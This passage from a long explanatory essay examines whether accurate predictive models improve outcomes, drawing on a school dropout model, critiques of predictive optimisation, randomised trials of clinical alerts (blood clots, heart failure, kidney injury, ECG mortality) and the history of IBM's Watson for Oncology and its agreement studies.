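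They argue that the gap between 61% and 68% would not matter for deciding whom to help. If help raises a pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points unless that chance is already close to 100%, helping 1,000 pupils from either group produces 50 more graduates.

The argument assumes that help has an equal effect on both groups of pupils. If help instead prevents one in six failures to graduate on time, choosing pupils individually does more good. Among 1,000 pupils chosen that way, 390 would otherwise fail to graduate on time, so help would produce 65 more graduates, compared with 53 among 1,000 chosen by school. But choosing by school could also produce more graduates, because those pupils had better attendance and test scores, so they were closer to graduating and perhaps easier to help. Nobody has measured how the effect of help compares between the two groups, and a more accurate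 dropout model would not provide that information.

Choosing by school passes over struggling pupils in successful schools. Its main advantage is that it allows help that benefits a whole school, such as smaller classes and better buildings, which a list of individual names does not lead to. Perdomo told The Markup (2023), a news site that investigated the system, that predictions for whole schools offer a "much more actionable way" to improve graduation.

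### The case against predictive optimization

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue against such systems in general. They define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict a person's future and making decisions about that person based on the prediction. They collected 47 examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and examined eight closely, including tools for bail, hiring, lending and child protection. They describe seven flaws that they consider common and hard to fix with better engineering, and conclude that any such system should be presumed illegitimate unless its developer can show how it avoids them.

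The flaw most relevant to PRISM and the Wisconsin system is that a correct prediction may lead to a bad decision. A prediction can also be self-fulfilling. For example, a court may set high bail because a defendant is predicted to reoffend, and the high bail may make reoffending more likely. Another flaw is that a model may predict the wrong thing. The company Optum used health care costs to stand in for medical need, so its model underestimated the needs of people who were ill but had poor access to care. PRISM has a milder form of this problem, because an emergency admission is sometimes exactly what a patient needs.

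Wang and colleagues also argue that social outcomes are hard to predict accurately. Wisconsin's system is a partial exception because it ranked pupils accurately years before they were due to graduate, but most of the pupils it labelled high-risk still graduated on time.

An agency without a model still has to decide whom to help, which is one difficulty with calling these systems illegitimate by default. Liu and colleagues point out that it would usually rely on fixed categories or staff discretion, which can also be inaccurate and biased. The default also covers decisions whose mistakes do very different amounts of harm. A school that tutors a pupil who would have graduated anyway wastes some of a tutor's time, while someone jailed who would have returned for trial may lose a job or a home. It seems reasonable to demand much stronger evidence from the developer of a system that informs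 jailing decisions, and Wang and colleagues are most convincing about such decisions.

### Decisions that need only a prediction

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues gave the best-known defence of prediction in *Prediction Policy Problems* (2015). They compare a person deciding whether to take an umbrella with a ruler deciding whether to hold a rain dance during a drought. The ruler needs to know whether dancing causes rain, but the person with the umbrella only needs to know whether it will rain, because the umbrella does not affect the weather.

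They express the difference in a formula. Let a be the action, Y the outcome and V the value of the result. Then

dV/da = ∂V/∂a + (∂V/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂a).

The first term is the direct value of acting, which may depend on the outcome Y. An umbrella is useful in rain but a nuisance in sunshine, so a forecast helps estimate this term. The last factor, ∂Y/∂a, is the effect of the action on the outcome. It is zero for the umbrella, because carrying one doesn't change whether it rains, but a rain dance is worthless unless it brings rain.

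Their medical example is hip and knee replacement. Recovery is painful and takes months, so a patient who will soon die of something else endures the pain without getting the benefit. If the operation hardly changes how long people live, a good prediction of survival can identify patients who should probably avoid it.

The defence is sound where it applies, but people can disagree about whether a decision is more like the umbrella or the rain dance. Bail looks like an umbrella problem if detention or a bail payment affects only what happens before trial. If it also makes people more likely to offend later, as Wang and colleagues suggest, the court needs to know that effect too.

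Reviewing a patient because of a high PRISM score is meant to prevent an admission, so the case for it depends on whether GPs can keep patients out of hospital. A health board would not need to know that if it used the same scores to plan how many beds to staff next winter. It would have to correct PRISM's calibration first, because underestimating the risks of the sickest patients could leave it short of beds.

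## Accurate warnings tested in randomised trials

The Welsh practices received a list of names and had to work out for themselves what to offer. A hospital can give a doctor a more specific warning about a patient already in its care, and the doctor can prescribe something the same day. Four large randomised trials tested warnings of this kind. Patients did no better in three, and fewer patients died in the fourth.

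### Blood clots in children

Children in hospital sometimes develop blood clots in their veins, and the main risk factor is a central line, a tube that runs into a large vein. Anticoagulants such as heparin reduce clotting but can cause bleeding. Researchers at Vanderbilt University in Nashville built a model that estimates each child's risk of a clot from facts in the hospital record, such as a central line, recent surgery or a history of cancer. The model had an AUC of 0.90 before the trial.

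*Model-Guided Decision-Making for Thromboprophylaxis and Hospital-Acquired Thromboembolic Events Among Hospitalized Children* (Walker, French and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of the model on 17,427 admissions to Vanderbilt's children's hospital. The software randomly assigned each admission to one of two groups and calculated every child's risk daily, but staff acted on the results in only one group. When a child in that group reached a risk of 2.5%, a haematologist (a specialist in blood disorders) read the child's record and decided whether a preventive dose of an anticoagulant was suitable. If it was, the haematologist recommended it to the child's doctors by phone or in person.

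In the control group, the model flagged 50 of the 58 children who developed a clot and only 10% of those who did not. Its AUC in that group was 0.80, lower than before, which Walker and colleagues think may be partly due to the daily updating. Because clots are rare, about 19 of every 20 flagged children in the group never developed one.

Clots occurred in 0.7% of admissions in the control group (58 of 8,710) and 0.9% in the group with the model (77 of 8,717). The increase could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 fewer clots per 1,000 admissions to 4.8 more, so any benefit is probably small.

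Few of the flagged children received the drug:

| Step | Admissions |
|---|---|
| Model flagged the child | 974 |
| Haematologist reviewed the record | 490 |
| Haematologist recommended an anticoagulant | 287 |
| Child's doctors started it | 74 |

The team did not review half of the flagged children because it did not work at weekends or on holidays. The haematologists then ruled out 203 children, for instance because they were very premature, faced major surgery or were about to go home. The children's doctors followed only 26% of the remaining recommendations. Some expected to discharge the child or remove the central line soon, and many feared bleeding.

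These refusals probably don't explain most of the result, although Walker and colleagues attribute it chiefly to them. Of the 213 children whose doctors declined the advice, 9 developed a clot. Even if every doctor had agreed and the drug had prevented all 9 clots, the group with the model would still have had 68, compared with 58 in the control group.

Most of the losses came before any recommendation was made. F. Perry Wilson, a kidney specialist at Yale, points out in a commentary for The Hospitalist that the model flagged 71 of the 77 children with clots, but only 16 of them ever had a recommendation. He estimates that weekends account for about 40% of the rest, and that the others had some reason not to take an anticoagulant.

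The drug may not have worked well either. Of the 74 children who received it on the haematologists' advice, 7 (9.5%) developed a clot, compared with 5.4% of flagged children in the control group. Doctors probably accepted the advice for the children at greatest risk, and after adjustment for predicted risk, the difference could be due to chance. Walker and colleagues suggest that the standard dose may have been too low. Faustino and Raffini (2017) had noted in *Prevention of Hospital-Acquired Venous Thromboembolism in Children* that randomised trials in children had not shown that such drugs prevent clots caused by central lines.

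The doctors who refused had a legitimate concern about bleeding. They may have overestimated the risk, since the treated children had three minor bleeds and no major ones. But 74 children are too few to be sure, because a group that small could have no major bleeds even if the true rate were as high as 4%.

### A risk of death without advice

REVEAL-HF, a trial at four Yale hospitals, covered 3,124 adults in hospital with heart failure. For 1,590 of them, the doctor entering orders saw an estimate of the patient's risk of dying within a year, with a coloured bar that ran from very low to very high, but no recommendation. Doctors saw no estimate for the other 1,534 patients.

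Within a year, 38.9% of the first group and 39.3% of the second had died or returned to hospital, according to a report in The Hospitalist. Doctors prescribed the recommended drugs at similar rates in both groups, and the use of implanted defibrillators, mechanical pumps and transplants did not differ significantly. Among high-risk patients, doctors referred 16% of those with the alert to palliative care and 23% of those without it, a difference that could be chance.

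Tariq Ahmad, who led the trial, acknowledged that many doctors may have paid little attention to the alert. He also told Healio (2022), a medical news site, that doctors do not know what to do with a risk score without a recommendation. That would be true even if every doctor had read and believed the score. Doctors choose most heart failure drugs by the type of heart failure, so a patient with a 40% risk and one with a 10% risk often qualify for the same drugs. A doctor who had already prescribed them would have had no reason to change anything.

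The researchers acknowledge that the estimates may have helped some smaller group of patients. They said the trial was too small to detect this, according to AJMC, another medical news outlet.

### An alert for an injury already under way

*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested an alert that detects a sudden loss of kidney function after it has begun, rather than predicting it. Doctors often miss this injury because it causes no symptoms. The software looks for a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. Of the 6,030 patients enrolled at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island, only 11 were wrongly identified as having the injury, because of laboratory errors.

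An alert appeared for a random half of the patients when anyone who could write orders opened the record. It offered a menu of tests but no advice about the individual patient. Staff responded a little. They recorded the diagnosis for 70% of patients with the alert and 63% of those without it, and ordered intravenous fluids for 38% and 35%, respectively. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with the alert and 20.9% of those without it had died, needed dialysis or lost further kidney function.

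The results were worse at the two hospitals that did not train doctors. Among their 765 patients, 15.6% of those with the alert died, compared with 8.6% of those without it. A difference that large would arise by chance only about three times in 1,000. The death rate without the alert also matched the rate at the same hospitals two years earlier, so the difference was not due to an unusually low death rate in the control group. Before the alert was running at either hospital, the researchers had already decided to compare results between hospitals.

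However, the researchers grouped the hospitals by teaching status only after seeing the results. Six hospitals make 15 possible pairs, so chance could produce a gap this striking in at least one pair in as many as four or five of every 100 such trials. That calculation is somewhat harsh, because teaching status is a natural way to group hospitals. Adjusting for differences between the patients lowered the estimated increase in the risk of death from 82% to 58%.

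Any explanation of the extra deaths in the two smaller hospitals also has to account for the four larger ones, where 7.9% of patients died with the alert and 9.0% without it. Across all six hospitals, the death rate was 8.9% both with and without the alert. Anyone who concludes that the alert killed patients in the smaller hospitals therefore has some reason to think that it saved patients in the larger ones. Chance variation around no effect would produce much the same pattern.

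Wilson and colleagues looked for a cause of the deaths but found none; extra fluids, changes in medication and the number of other alerts did not explain them. They call the finding "hypothesis generating", which seems right. Their statement that the assumption of minimal risk "proved incorrect" goes further than the evidence. The result is a good reason to monitor deaths when a hospital introduces such an alert, but it does not establish that alerts are dangerous in non-teaching hospitals.

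Later evidence on kidney alerts is slightly more favourable. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies covering 41,837 patients. Alerts were associated with a lower risk of the injury getting worse, but not with fewer deaths.

Wilson's group also tested a more specific alert, for patients with acute kidney injury who were taking drugs that could aggravate it (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, 2023). The alert led doctors to stop the drugs more often, but outcomes improved only in a subgroup of patients (Zoler, *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression*, 2022).

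### Fewer deaths after an electrocardiogram warning

The best result comes from a trial in Taiwan of 15,965 patients of 39 physicians. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, tested a model that estimates a patient's risk of death from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. For a randomly chosen half of the patients, the physician received the model's report, and a warning if the patient scored higher than 95% of people in earlier data. About one patient in ten scored that high.

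Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients died in the group with warnings and 4.3% in the control group. The hazard ratio, which compares the death rates over time, was 0.83 (95% confidence interval, 0.70 to 0.99). Among patients with high-risk ECGs, the hazard ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90), and those whose physicians had the warning received more intensive care. In *When medical AI is lifesaving*, Topol counted 88 earlier randomised trials of medical AI, none of which had death as its main outcome.

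Lin and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how the warnings saved lives. The difference in overall death rates is equivalent to about 56 deaths. Among patients with high-risk ECGs, deaths from heart disease fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, a difference of roughly 18 deaths if each group had about 800 such patients. Most of the deaths prevented would then have had other causes. This is possible, because the score also predicted death from sepsis, and closer monitoring can help patients whatever their illness.

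The result is also barely statistically significant, and many of the researchers may profit from sales of the system outside Taiwan's military hospitals. A second team should repeat the trial before other hospitals count on a reduction of this size.

### What differed between the trials

| | Clots | Heart failure | Kidney injury | ECG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the warning | High risk of a clot | Risk of death within a year | Injury already present | High risk of death |
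| Who received it | The child's doctors, from a haematologist | Whoever entered orders | A median of seven staff per patient | The responsible physician |
| Suggested response | Start an anticoagulant | None | Menu of tests | None described |
| Change in care | Anticoagulants for 2.7% instead of 1.8% | None found | Slightly more fluids and tests | More intensive care for high-risk patients |
| Change in outcomes | None found | None found | None overall | Fewer deaths |

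A warning can be specific, go to a named person and come with something to do, and still fail, as the one in the clot trial did. The ECG warning was hardly more specific than the one in REVEAL-HF, since both alerted a doctor that a patient might die.

Another ECG trial makes that explanation even less convincing. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* tested an AI that checks ECGs for signs of a weakly pumping heart. Doctors had an obvious next step, an ultrasound scan of the heart, but they ordered one for 17.1% of patients with the AI reading and 17.3% without it. Death rates were also similar, at 4.3% and 4.5%.

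A more plausible explanation is that doctors could respond more readily to some warnings than to others. A physician who gets a warning about a patient in hospital can examine the patient again, order closer monitoring or arrange intensive care, and any of these might help even before anyone has identified the danger. The same may be true of the sepsis alerts in SCREEN. A doctor can do much less today about a one-year risk of death from heart failure. REVEAL-HF also showed doctors a figure for every patient, including those at low risk, whereas the ECG system sent warnings only about the highest scores. But the patients and hospitals differed as well, and none of the trials randomly varied the form of the warning, so these explanations remain guesses.

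### The chain from prediction to benefit

A warning helps a patient only if several things happen in turn. The model has to flag someone who would otherwise come to harm. Someone who can respond must then see the warning, believe it and act on it, and the action has to work. Multiplying these steps gives the share of bad outcomes that the system prevents:

share prevented = flagged × seen × believed × acted on × action works.

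Each factor after the first is a share of the patients who got past the step before. Suppose the model flags 90% of patients who would otherwise die, doctors see 70% of those warnings and believe 60% of the ones they see, they act on half of the ones they believe, and the action saves 30% of the patients who receive it. The result is

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 0.06.

If a model flagged nine in ten of the patients who would otherwise die, treating them would prevent about 5.7% of deaths. A perfect model would raise that only to 6.3%, while doubling the treatment's effectiveness would raise it to 11%.

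In the clot trial, 74 of the 974 flagged children (7.6%) received the drug on the haematologists' advice. If the drug had halved the treated children's risk, and the model had caught 86% of clots as it did in the control group, the programme would have prevented about 3% of clots. That is about two clots, far too few for the trial to detect.

A negative trial may also have missed a benefit this small. If 4% of patients normally die and a warning prevents 6% of those deaths, researchers would need well over 200,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. REVEAL-HF and the kidney trial were much too small to rule out such an effect.

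The same arithmetic suggests that the ECG trial overestimated the benefit. Deaths among high-risk patients fell by about 31%, which corresponds to the product of the last four factors. If physicians changed the care of half of these patients, the changes would have had to prevent about 60% of deaths in that half, and few hospital treatments work that well. At the lower end of the confidence interval, a 10% reduction, the changes would have had to prevent about 20%, which is more plausible.

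### Reviews of many trials

Reviews find the same gap between accuracy and benefit, although most of the trials they cover report some success. *Clinical impact and quality of randomized controlled trials* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2021) examined 65 trials of prediction tools from 2010 to 2020, of which 38.5% showed no benefit on their main outcome. Poor models do not seem to explain this, because the median AUC in external validation was 0.83 where reported. Tools based on machine learning succeeded more often than those based on traditional statistics, but the advantage disappeared among the 17 trials with a low risk of bias.

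The latest general review, *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, October 2026), covers 54 trials, and 40 had positive results. Many of the trials tested chatbots or software that reads images. Tools that predict events or support decisions had more mixed results. In one trial, software identified 4.6 times as many missing diagnoses as usual practice, but doctors accepted only 22% of its alerts and quality measures did not significantly improve.

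Ceccarelli and colleagues conclude that such tools work better as part of a hospital's routine than as an extra alert. They cite a pneumonia tool in American emergency departments that was associated with 38% lower odds of death within 30 days. They acknowledge that they inferred this pattern by comparing trials afterwards. The clot trial also shows that a personal call from a specialist can fail.

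The number of positive trials is also a poor guide to whether patients live longer or better. Ong, Ang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, found a significant benefit in 22 of 31 trials, mostly on intermediate measures such as scan time. Only three had death, a new vascular event or the return of disease as their main outcome.

All three of those trials were positive. One was the Taiwanese ECG trial, and another was a Chinese trial of 21,603 stroke patients, in which decision support lowered the rate of new strokes, heart attacks and vascular deaths by about a quarter. But REVEAL-HF, which counted deaths and readmissions and found no effect, is not among the 31, perhaps because Ong and colleagues did not class its algorithm as AI. In the largest trial they include, which covered 1.55 million patients in the United Kingdom, introducing AI stethoscopes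 did not increase diagnoses of heart failure.

### If doctors ignore the warnings, should the system act?

Someone could also use these trials to argue for autonomous action. If most of the benefit disappears because doctors overlook or reject warnings, a hospital could let the software place the order itself. In the illustrative chain, that would raise the three human factors to 100% and the share of deaths prevented from 6% to 27%.

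That calculation assumes the action works as well for patients whose doctors would have refused it. It also leaves out everyone who was never going to have the bad outcome. In the clot trial, software that ordered an anticoagulant for all 974 flagged children would have given it to more than 900 who would not have had a clot. The haematologists ruled out 41% of the children they reviewed. At that rate, about 400 of the 974 would have been unsuitable or had little to gain.

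A hospital could instead let the software carry out only the recommendations that a haematologist had approved. But a person would still approve each decision, and the software could have prevented at most the nine clots among children whose doctors refused the recommendation. Of those children, 4.2% had clots, compared with 5.4% of flagged children in the control group, so nothing in the trial suggests that the refusals were mistakes.

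In REVEAL-HF, the software had no order to place. Wilson and colleagues note that no treatment has been proven to limit the damage from kidney injury. If the extra fluids did harm some patients, a system that ordered fluids automatically would have harmed more. When a treatment does more harm than good, low uptake protects patients, but uptake stays low only if doctors do not simply accept whatever the system recommends.

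Ceccarelli and colleagues describe a Danish trial that makes a stronger case for letting the system act. A model analysed emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest and alerted dispatchers. Dispatchers recognised 93.7% of arrests with the alerts and 90.5% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The model detected more arrests than the dispatchers did, but they often ignored its alerts.

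Prompt chest compressions save lives in cardiac arrest, so a patient can die if a dispatcher ignores an alert. Software that started the cardiac arrest procedure itself, unless the dispatcher stopped it, might save more patients, but it would also send some ambulances to people who did not need them and delay help for others. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning calls to the automatic procedure or the ordinary alert, then comparing how many patients survived and how long other callers waited for help.

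## IBM's Watson for Oncology

Most of the warnings in these trials left the choice of treatment to the doctor. Watson for Oncology, which IBM began selling to hospitals in the mid-2010s, recommended specific treatments for individual cancer patients, and a doctor then decided whether to follow the advice. IBM's main evidence for the system was how often Watson recommended the same treatment that doctors chose, which cannot show whether any patient was better off.

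### What IBM promised and what it built

Watson became famous in 2011, when it won the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*. IBM then turned to medicine, especially cancer, where doctors struggle to keep up with new research. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) cites an estimate that doctors have 4.6 hours a week to do so. IBM hoped that a computer could process the journals, guidelines and medical records and give patients everywhere the advice of a leading specialist. An IBM sales representative said that Watson could even find new approaches to treatment, according to Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a reprint of a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT.

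At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week entering patients' details into Watson for Oncology and then clicked a button labelled "Ask Watson". The system sorted possible treatments into recommended (green), for consideration (orange) and not recommended (red), and displayed articles supporting its advice. Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient for Watson products.

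Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer hospital in New York that agreed in 2012 to train Watson, taught it which treatments to recommend for patients with particular characteristics. Watson searched the medical literature only for articles to accompany recommendations that this training had already determined. The articles did not always fit the recommendations. Taewoo Kang, a South Korean breast surgeon, said Watson recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy, for some patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. He normally used taxanes only for patients whose cancer had spread. The supporting study was about such patients, and Watson could not explain its choice.

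STAT's reporters watched three of the New York specialists and five IBM engineers work out what Watson should recommend for bladder cancer that persisted after six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients. The radiation specialist pointed out that they did not have a randomised trial to support every decision, but they still had to choose. A green label could therefore reflect a large trial or the opinion of a few doctors.

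None of this training used patients' outcomes, such as how long they lived after each treatment. Watson copied the New York specialists' treatment policy and did not estimate treatment effects. Andrew Seidman, one of its lead trainers, defended this as the next best thing to randomised trials, because the hospital's doctors had treated so many patients. That experience is a reasonable basis for asking their opinion, but a hospital in another country, with different patients and drugs, cannot use it to check whether the opinion is right.

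### The separate project at MD Anderson

IBM also worked with the University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston on a different system, the Oncology Expert Advisor. MD Anderson abandoned this project, not Watson for Oncology, after spending $62.1 million.

The first contract dates from June 2012, and the hospital extended it 12 times, according to the business technology magazine CIO. The project began with one group of blood disorders, then expanded to five types of leukaemia and later lung cancer. IBM received almost $40 million and the consulting firm PwC more than $21 million. Lynda Chin, who led the project, told STAT that teaching a computer to read medical records, with their abbreviations and errors, was much harder than anyone had expected. She could not get enough data to learn which kinds of patients responded to which treatments. She said even 10,000 lung cancer patients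 was not a very big number.

In 2016 MD Anderson replaced its medical records software, and nobody adapted the advisor to the new system. IBM stopped supporting the advisor that September. By then the hospital had tried it only in internal pilots, and the hospital's agreement with IBM prohibited using it to treat patients.

The university's auditors reported in January 2017 that the project had not followed the rules for IT projects and that almost all the payments to IBM and PwC lacked the board's approval. MD Anderson had also awarded contracts without competition, and in two cases without a formal justification. The auditors said they were not judging the system's scientific basis or capabilities.

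Chin told Xconomy, in *UT's Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*, that the advisor was a technical success and that the project's goals naturally changed because it was an experiment. The university's chancellor partly agreed, but he said the records were too incomplete to show whether the contractors had met the revised goals. *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum* reports IBM's reply that the audit was about purchasing and that the system had achieved 90% accuracy in lung cancer. The audit is good evidence that the project was poorly managed, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the advice was sound. Nobody could measure the advice's effect on patients because the advisor never entered clinical use.

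### The internal documents

Andrew Norden, then deputy chief health officer of IBM's health division, gave two presentations inside the company in 2017 that provide better evidence about the advice itself. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) describes the presentations.

According to Norden's slides, one or two doctors trained Watson for each type of cancer, using patients they had invented. The number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, and nobody had consulted a statistician about how many the system needed. Some of Watson's advice differed from national guidelines, and customers and IBM's own specialists found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one example, Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man who had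 lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab can cause fatal bleeding, and its label carries a warning against giving it to such patients. A doctor at the Jupiter hospital told IBM that the hospital had bought Watson partly for marketing and could not use it for most cases.

IBM answered that it had released 11 updates in the past year and added national guidelines for several cancers. It also told Fortune that the report was not "an accurate or timely representation" (Morris, 2018, *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*). Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed that the bevacizumab advice came from a test and never concerned a real patient. It added that Watson was meant to supplement the treating doctor's judgement, not replace it.

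The hospital also defended the invented patients. It had first used real cases, but treatment changes so fast that old records do not reflect the newest care. This defence has merit, because training on real records would have taught Watson what doctors used to prescribe, and learning from those patients' outcomes would have raised the same confounding problems as the pneumonia records. But invented patients may lack the complications that make real decisions hard, and with only one or two trainers, nothing in the system corrected an individual doctor's unusual preferences. Some IBM executives also kept telling customers that Watson had learned from real patients.

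STAT found no mention in the documents of any patient being harmed. Morris overstated this finding as "no patients were harmed", which isn't known because no one seems to have checked systematically.

### Agreement with doctors

IBM and its partners supported the system with "concordance" studies, in which researchers entered patients' details into Watson and counted how often its advice matched the doctors' choice. As of 2017, all but one of these studies had come from a paying customer, had IBM staff among the authors, or both.

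Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, found 26 studies of Watson for Oncology and give a range of agreement from 23% to 96%. The results they list include:

| Patients | Number | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ovarian cancer, China | 24 | 96% |
| Breast cancer, India | 638 | 93% |
| Lung cancer, South Korea | 405 | 92% |
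| Metastatic breast cancer, China | 102 | 28% |
| Breast cancer, South Korea | 95 | 23% |
| Stomach cancer, China | 42 | 12% |

The stomach cancer figure is below the range given in the review's text. It comes from the same Chinese study as the 96%, so agreement ranged from very low to very high even within one study.

Part of the variation depends on what researchers count as agreement. Zhou, Zeng and Li had full details for 1,738 patients. The doctors' choice was in Watson's green group (recommended) for 55% of them, in the orange group (for consideration) for 29%, and in the red group (not recommended) for 10%. Watson did not list it for the other 6%. Agreement was therefore 55% if only green counted and 84% if orange counted too. The looser rule is a weak test, because a system that rated every treatment orange would score 100%.

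An early report of the Indian study gave 90% agreement overall, but 80% for patients whose cancer had not spread and 45% for those whose cancer had spread. An overall rate cannot exceed the rates in both groups, so the researchers presumably counted agreement more generously to get the 90%. Norden said that they had not designed the study to show whether the doctors or the machine were right, but also that the 90% validated the system as useful, according to Fierce Biotech's *Study: IBM Watson agrees with cancer docs on treatment options 90% of the time*. He was more critical inside IBM, where one of his 2017 presentations described the agreement studies as "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely" and warned that a rigorous study could embarrass the company.

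Agreement can also change while the software stays the same. When South Korea's health insurance system began paying for newer biologic drugs for colorectal cancer, doctors started prescribing them, but Watson kept recommending the older chemotherapy. Agreement for patients with metastatic disease fell from 64% to 20%. In Qingdao, China, Watson agreed with a team of specialists on 128 of 235 patients with stomach cancer, or 54%. For 55 of the other 107, the specialists had chosen S-1 plus oxaliplatin, a drug combination that Watson did not include. Adding it would have raised agreement to 78%, according to *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020), but would not have changed any of these patients' treatment.

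Adapting Watson to local practice in this way can make it less useful to the doctors who already follow that practice. Nan Chen, who ran the Watson programme at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok, said that its doctors saw little point in training Watson on their own treatments and then having it recommend those treatments to them.

### Why agreement cannot show benefit

When Watson and the doctor agree, the patient gets the treatment they would have had anyway. Both may be right or both may be wrong, and the outcome is the same without Watson. The advice can change an outcome only when the two disagree and the doctor switches:

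average benefit = share of disagreements × share in which the doctor switches × average gain from switching.

An agreement study measures only how often Watson and doctors choose the same treatment. Suppose they agree on 90 of 100 patients and the doctors follow Watson on the other ten. If Watson's choice is better for eight of those ten and worse for two, more patients gain than lose, but if the numbers are reversed, the system does harm. Agreement is 90% in both cases. A system that always agreed with doctors would have no effect on treatment.

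A system that agrees closely with specialists could save time or reassure a doctor working alone. A hospital in Bengaluru could discuss only one in six of its cases at a full meeting of specialists, and one of its doctors valued Watson for producing similar advice in seconds. But researchers would have to measure those benefits directly. Norden told STAT that a trial was as unnecessary as a randomised trial of parachutes. The comparison fails because a person who jumps without a parachute almost certainly dies, while a patient without Watson still has an oncologist.

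In *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*, Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021) paired Watson's recommendations with the treatments that doctors at Bumrungrad had chosen without seeing those recommendations. To judge which treatment was better when the two differed, a panel of the hospital's cancer specialists rated each differing pair without knowing which treatment came from Watson.

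| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Identical, so not rated | 166 |
| Different but equally acceptable | 21 |
| Both acceptable, Watson's preferred | 18 |
| Both acceptable, the doctor's preferred | 14 |
| Only Watson's unacceptable | 47 |
| Only the doctor's unacceptable | 19 |
| Both unacceptable | 28 |

The panel preferred the doctor's treatment in 61 of the 313 pairs and Watson's in 37. In the panel's opinion, then, always following Watson would have made treatment worse more often than better. But a doctor who could tell when Watson's choice was better would have improved treatment in 37 pairs, or 12%. Some of the doctors' own choices were poor, such as an outdated treatment for rectal cancer, so good advice could have helped.

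The panel called a treatment acceptable if it followed the hospital's own practice, which favoured the hospital's doctors. On the other hand, the study left out patients for whom Watson's treatment was unavailable in Thailand, and several of the researchers worked for IBM. The panel never rated cases in which Watson and the doctor recommended the same treatment, so the study could not detect mistakes they shared.

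In an American study of breast cancer cases that Wu and colleagues summarise, breast cancer specialists agreed with Watson 81% of the time whether or not they had seen its advice. Among doctors with little experience of breast cancer, agreement rose from 63% to 88% once they saw it. These doctors may have been learning from the New York specialists or deferring to Watson, and we can't tell which from agreement rates alone. Many studies of language models as medical advisers also measure agreement, so they have the same weakness.

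### Comparing survival

A few researchers also compared how long patients lived. In the Qingdao study, patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice survived for an average of 30.0 months, compared with 16.4 months for the others. Tian and colleagues took this difference as support for the system.

But Watson had no influence on how these patients were treated, because other doctors entered the records into it after the specialists had chosen the treatments. At most, the difference could mean that the treatments Watson recommended worked better. It could also mean that Watson's recommendations tended to match the specialists' choices when patients were less ill. They matched for 77% of patients with stage I cancer and 48% of those with stage IV cancer, which has spread to distant parts of the body.

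An invented example shows how large a gap this can create. Suppose that 100 patients with early cancer live for 36 months on average and 100 with advanced cancer live for 12, whichever treatment they receive. Watson agrees with the doctors on 80 of the early cases and 40 of the advanced ones. Average survival is then:

where they agree: (80 × 36 + 40 × 12) / 120 = 28 months

where they disagree: (20 × 36 + 60 × 12) / 80 = 18 months

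The gap is ten months even though treatment makes no difference to anyone.

Tian and colleagues adjusted for stage and two other characteristics of the cancer. The hazard ratio was still 0.37, meaning that patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice died at little more than a third of the rate of the others. That difference seems too large to be an effect of treatment. About half of the disagreements were over S-1 plus oxaliplatin, which Tian and colleagues describe as similarly effective to the alternatives. If the 55 patients who received it had lived for an average of 30 months, the other 52 whose treatment differed from Watson's advice would have had to live for only about two months on average to bring the group's average down to 16.4 months. Yet 11 of those 52 had surgery after drug treatment, which the hospital offered to patients whose cancer had shrunk or disappeared. The calculation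 is rough, because only 70 of the 235 patients had died when the study ended. Still, the most likely explanation is that the two groups differed in ways the adjustment missed, such as how fit the patients were for standard treatment.

### What the doctor's veto achieved

In 2018 IBM said that 230 hospitals used its cancer and genomics products and that these had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients. Some hospitals had already rejected Watson. Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen dropped it after its doctors agreed with only about a third of the advice, which they thought relied too heavily on American studies. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its health data and analytics business to an investment firm, Francisco Partners. The products it listed in the announcement did not include Watson for Oncology.

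Doctors could overrule Watson, which probably prevented some harm. An oncologist would probably notice a recommendation to give bevacizumab to a patient who was already bleeding. But rejecting bad advice only returns the patient to the treatment they would have had without Watson, and the hospital has still paid the fee and a nurse has still entered the record. The patient benefits only if Watson suggests a better treatment than the doctor had in mind and the doctor recognises that it is better. At Jupiter, reporters watched doctors discuss a 73-year-old with lung cancer. Watson recommended a chemotherapy they were already considering. One doctor said that the articles Watson supplied made him more confident, but that he had learned nothing new from it.

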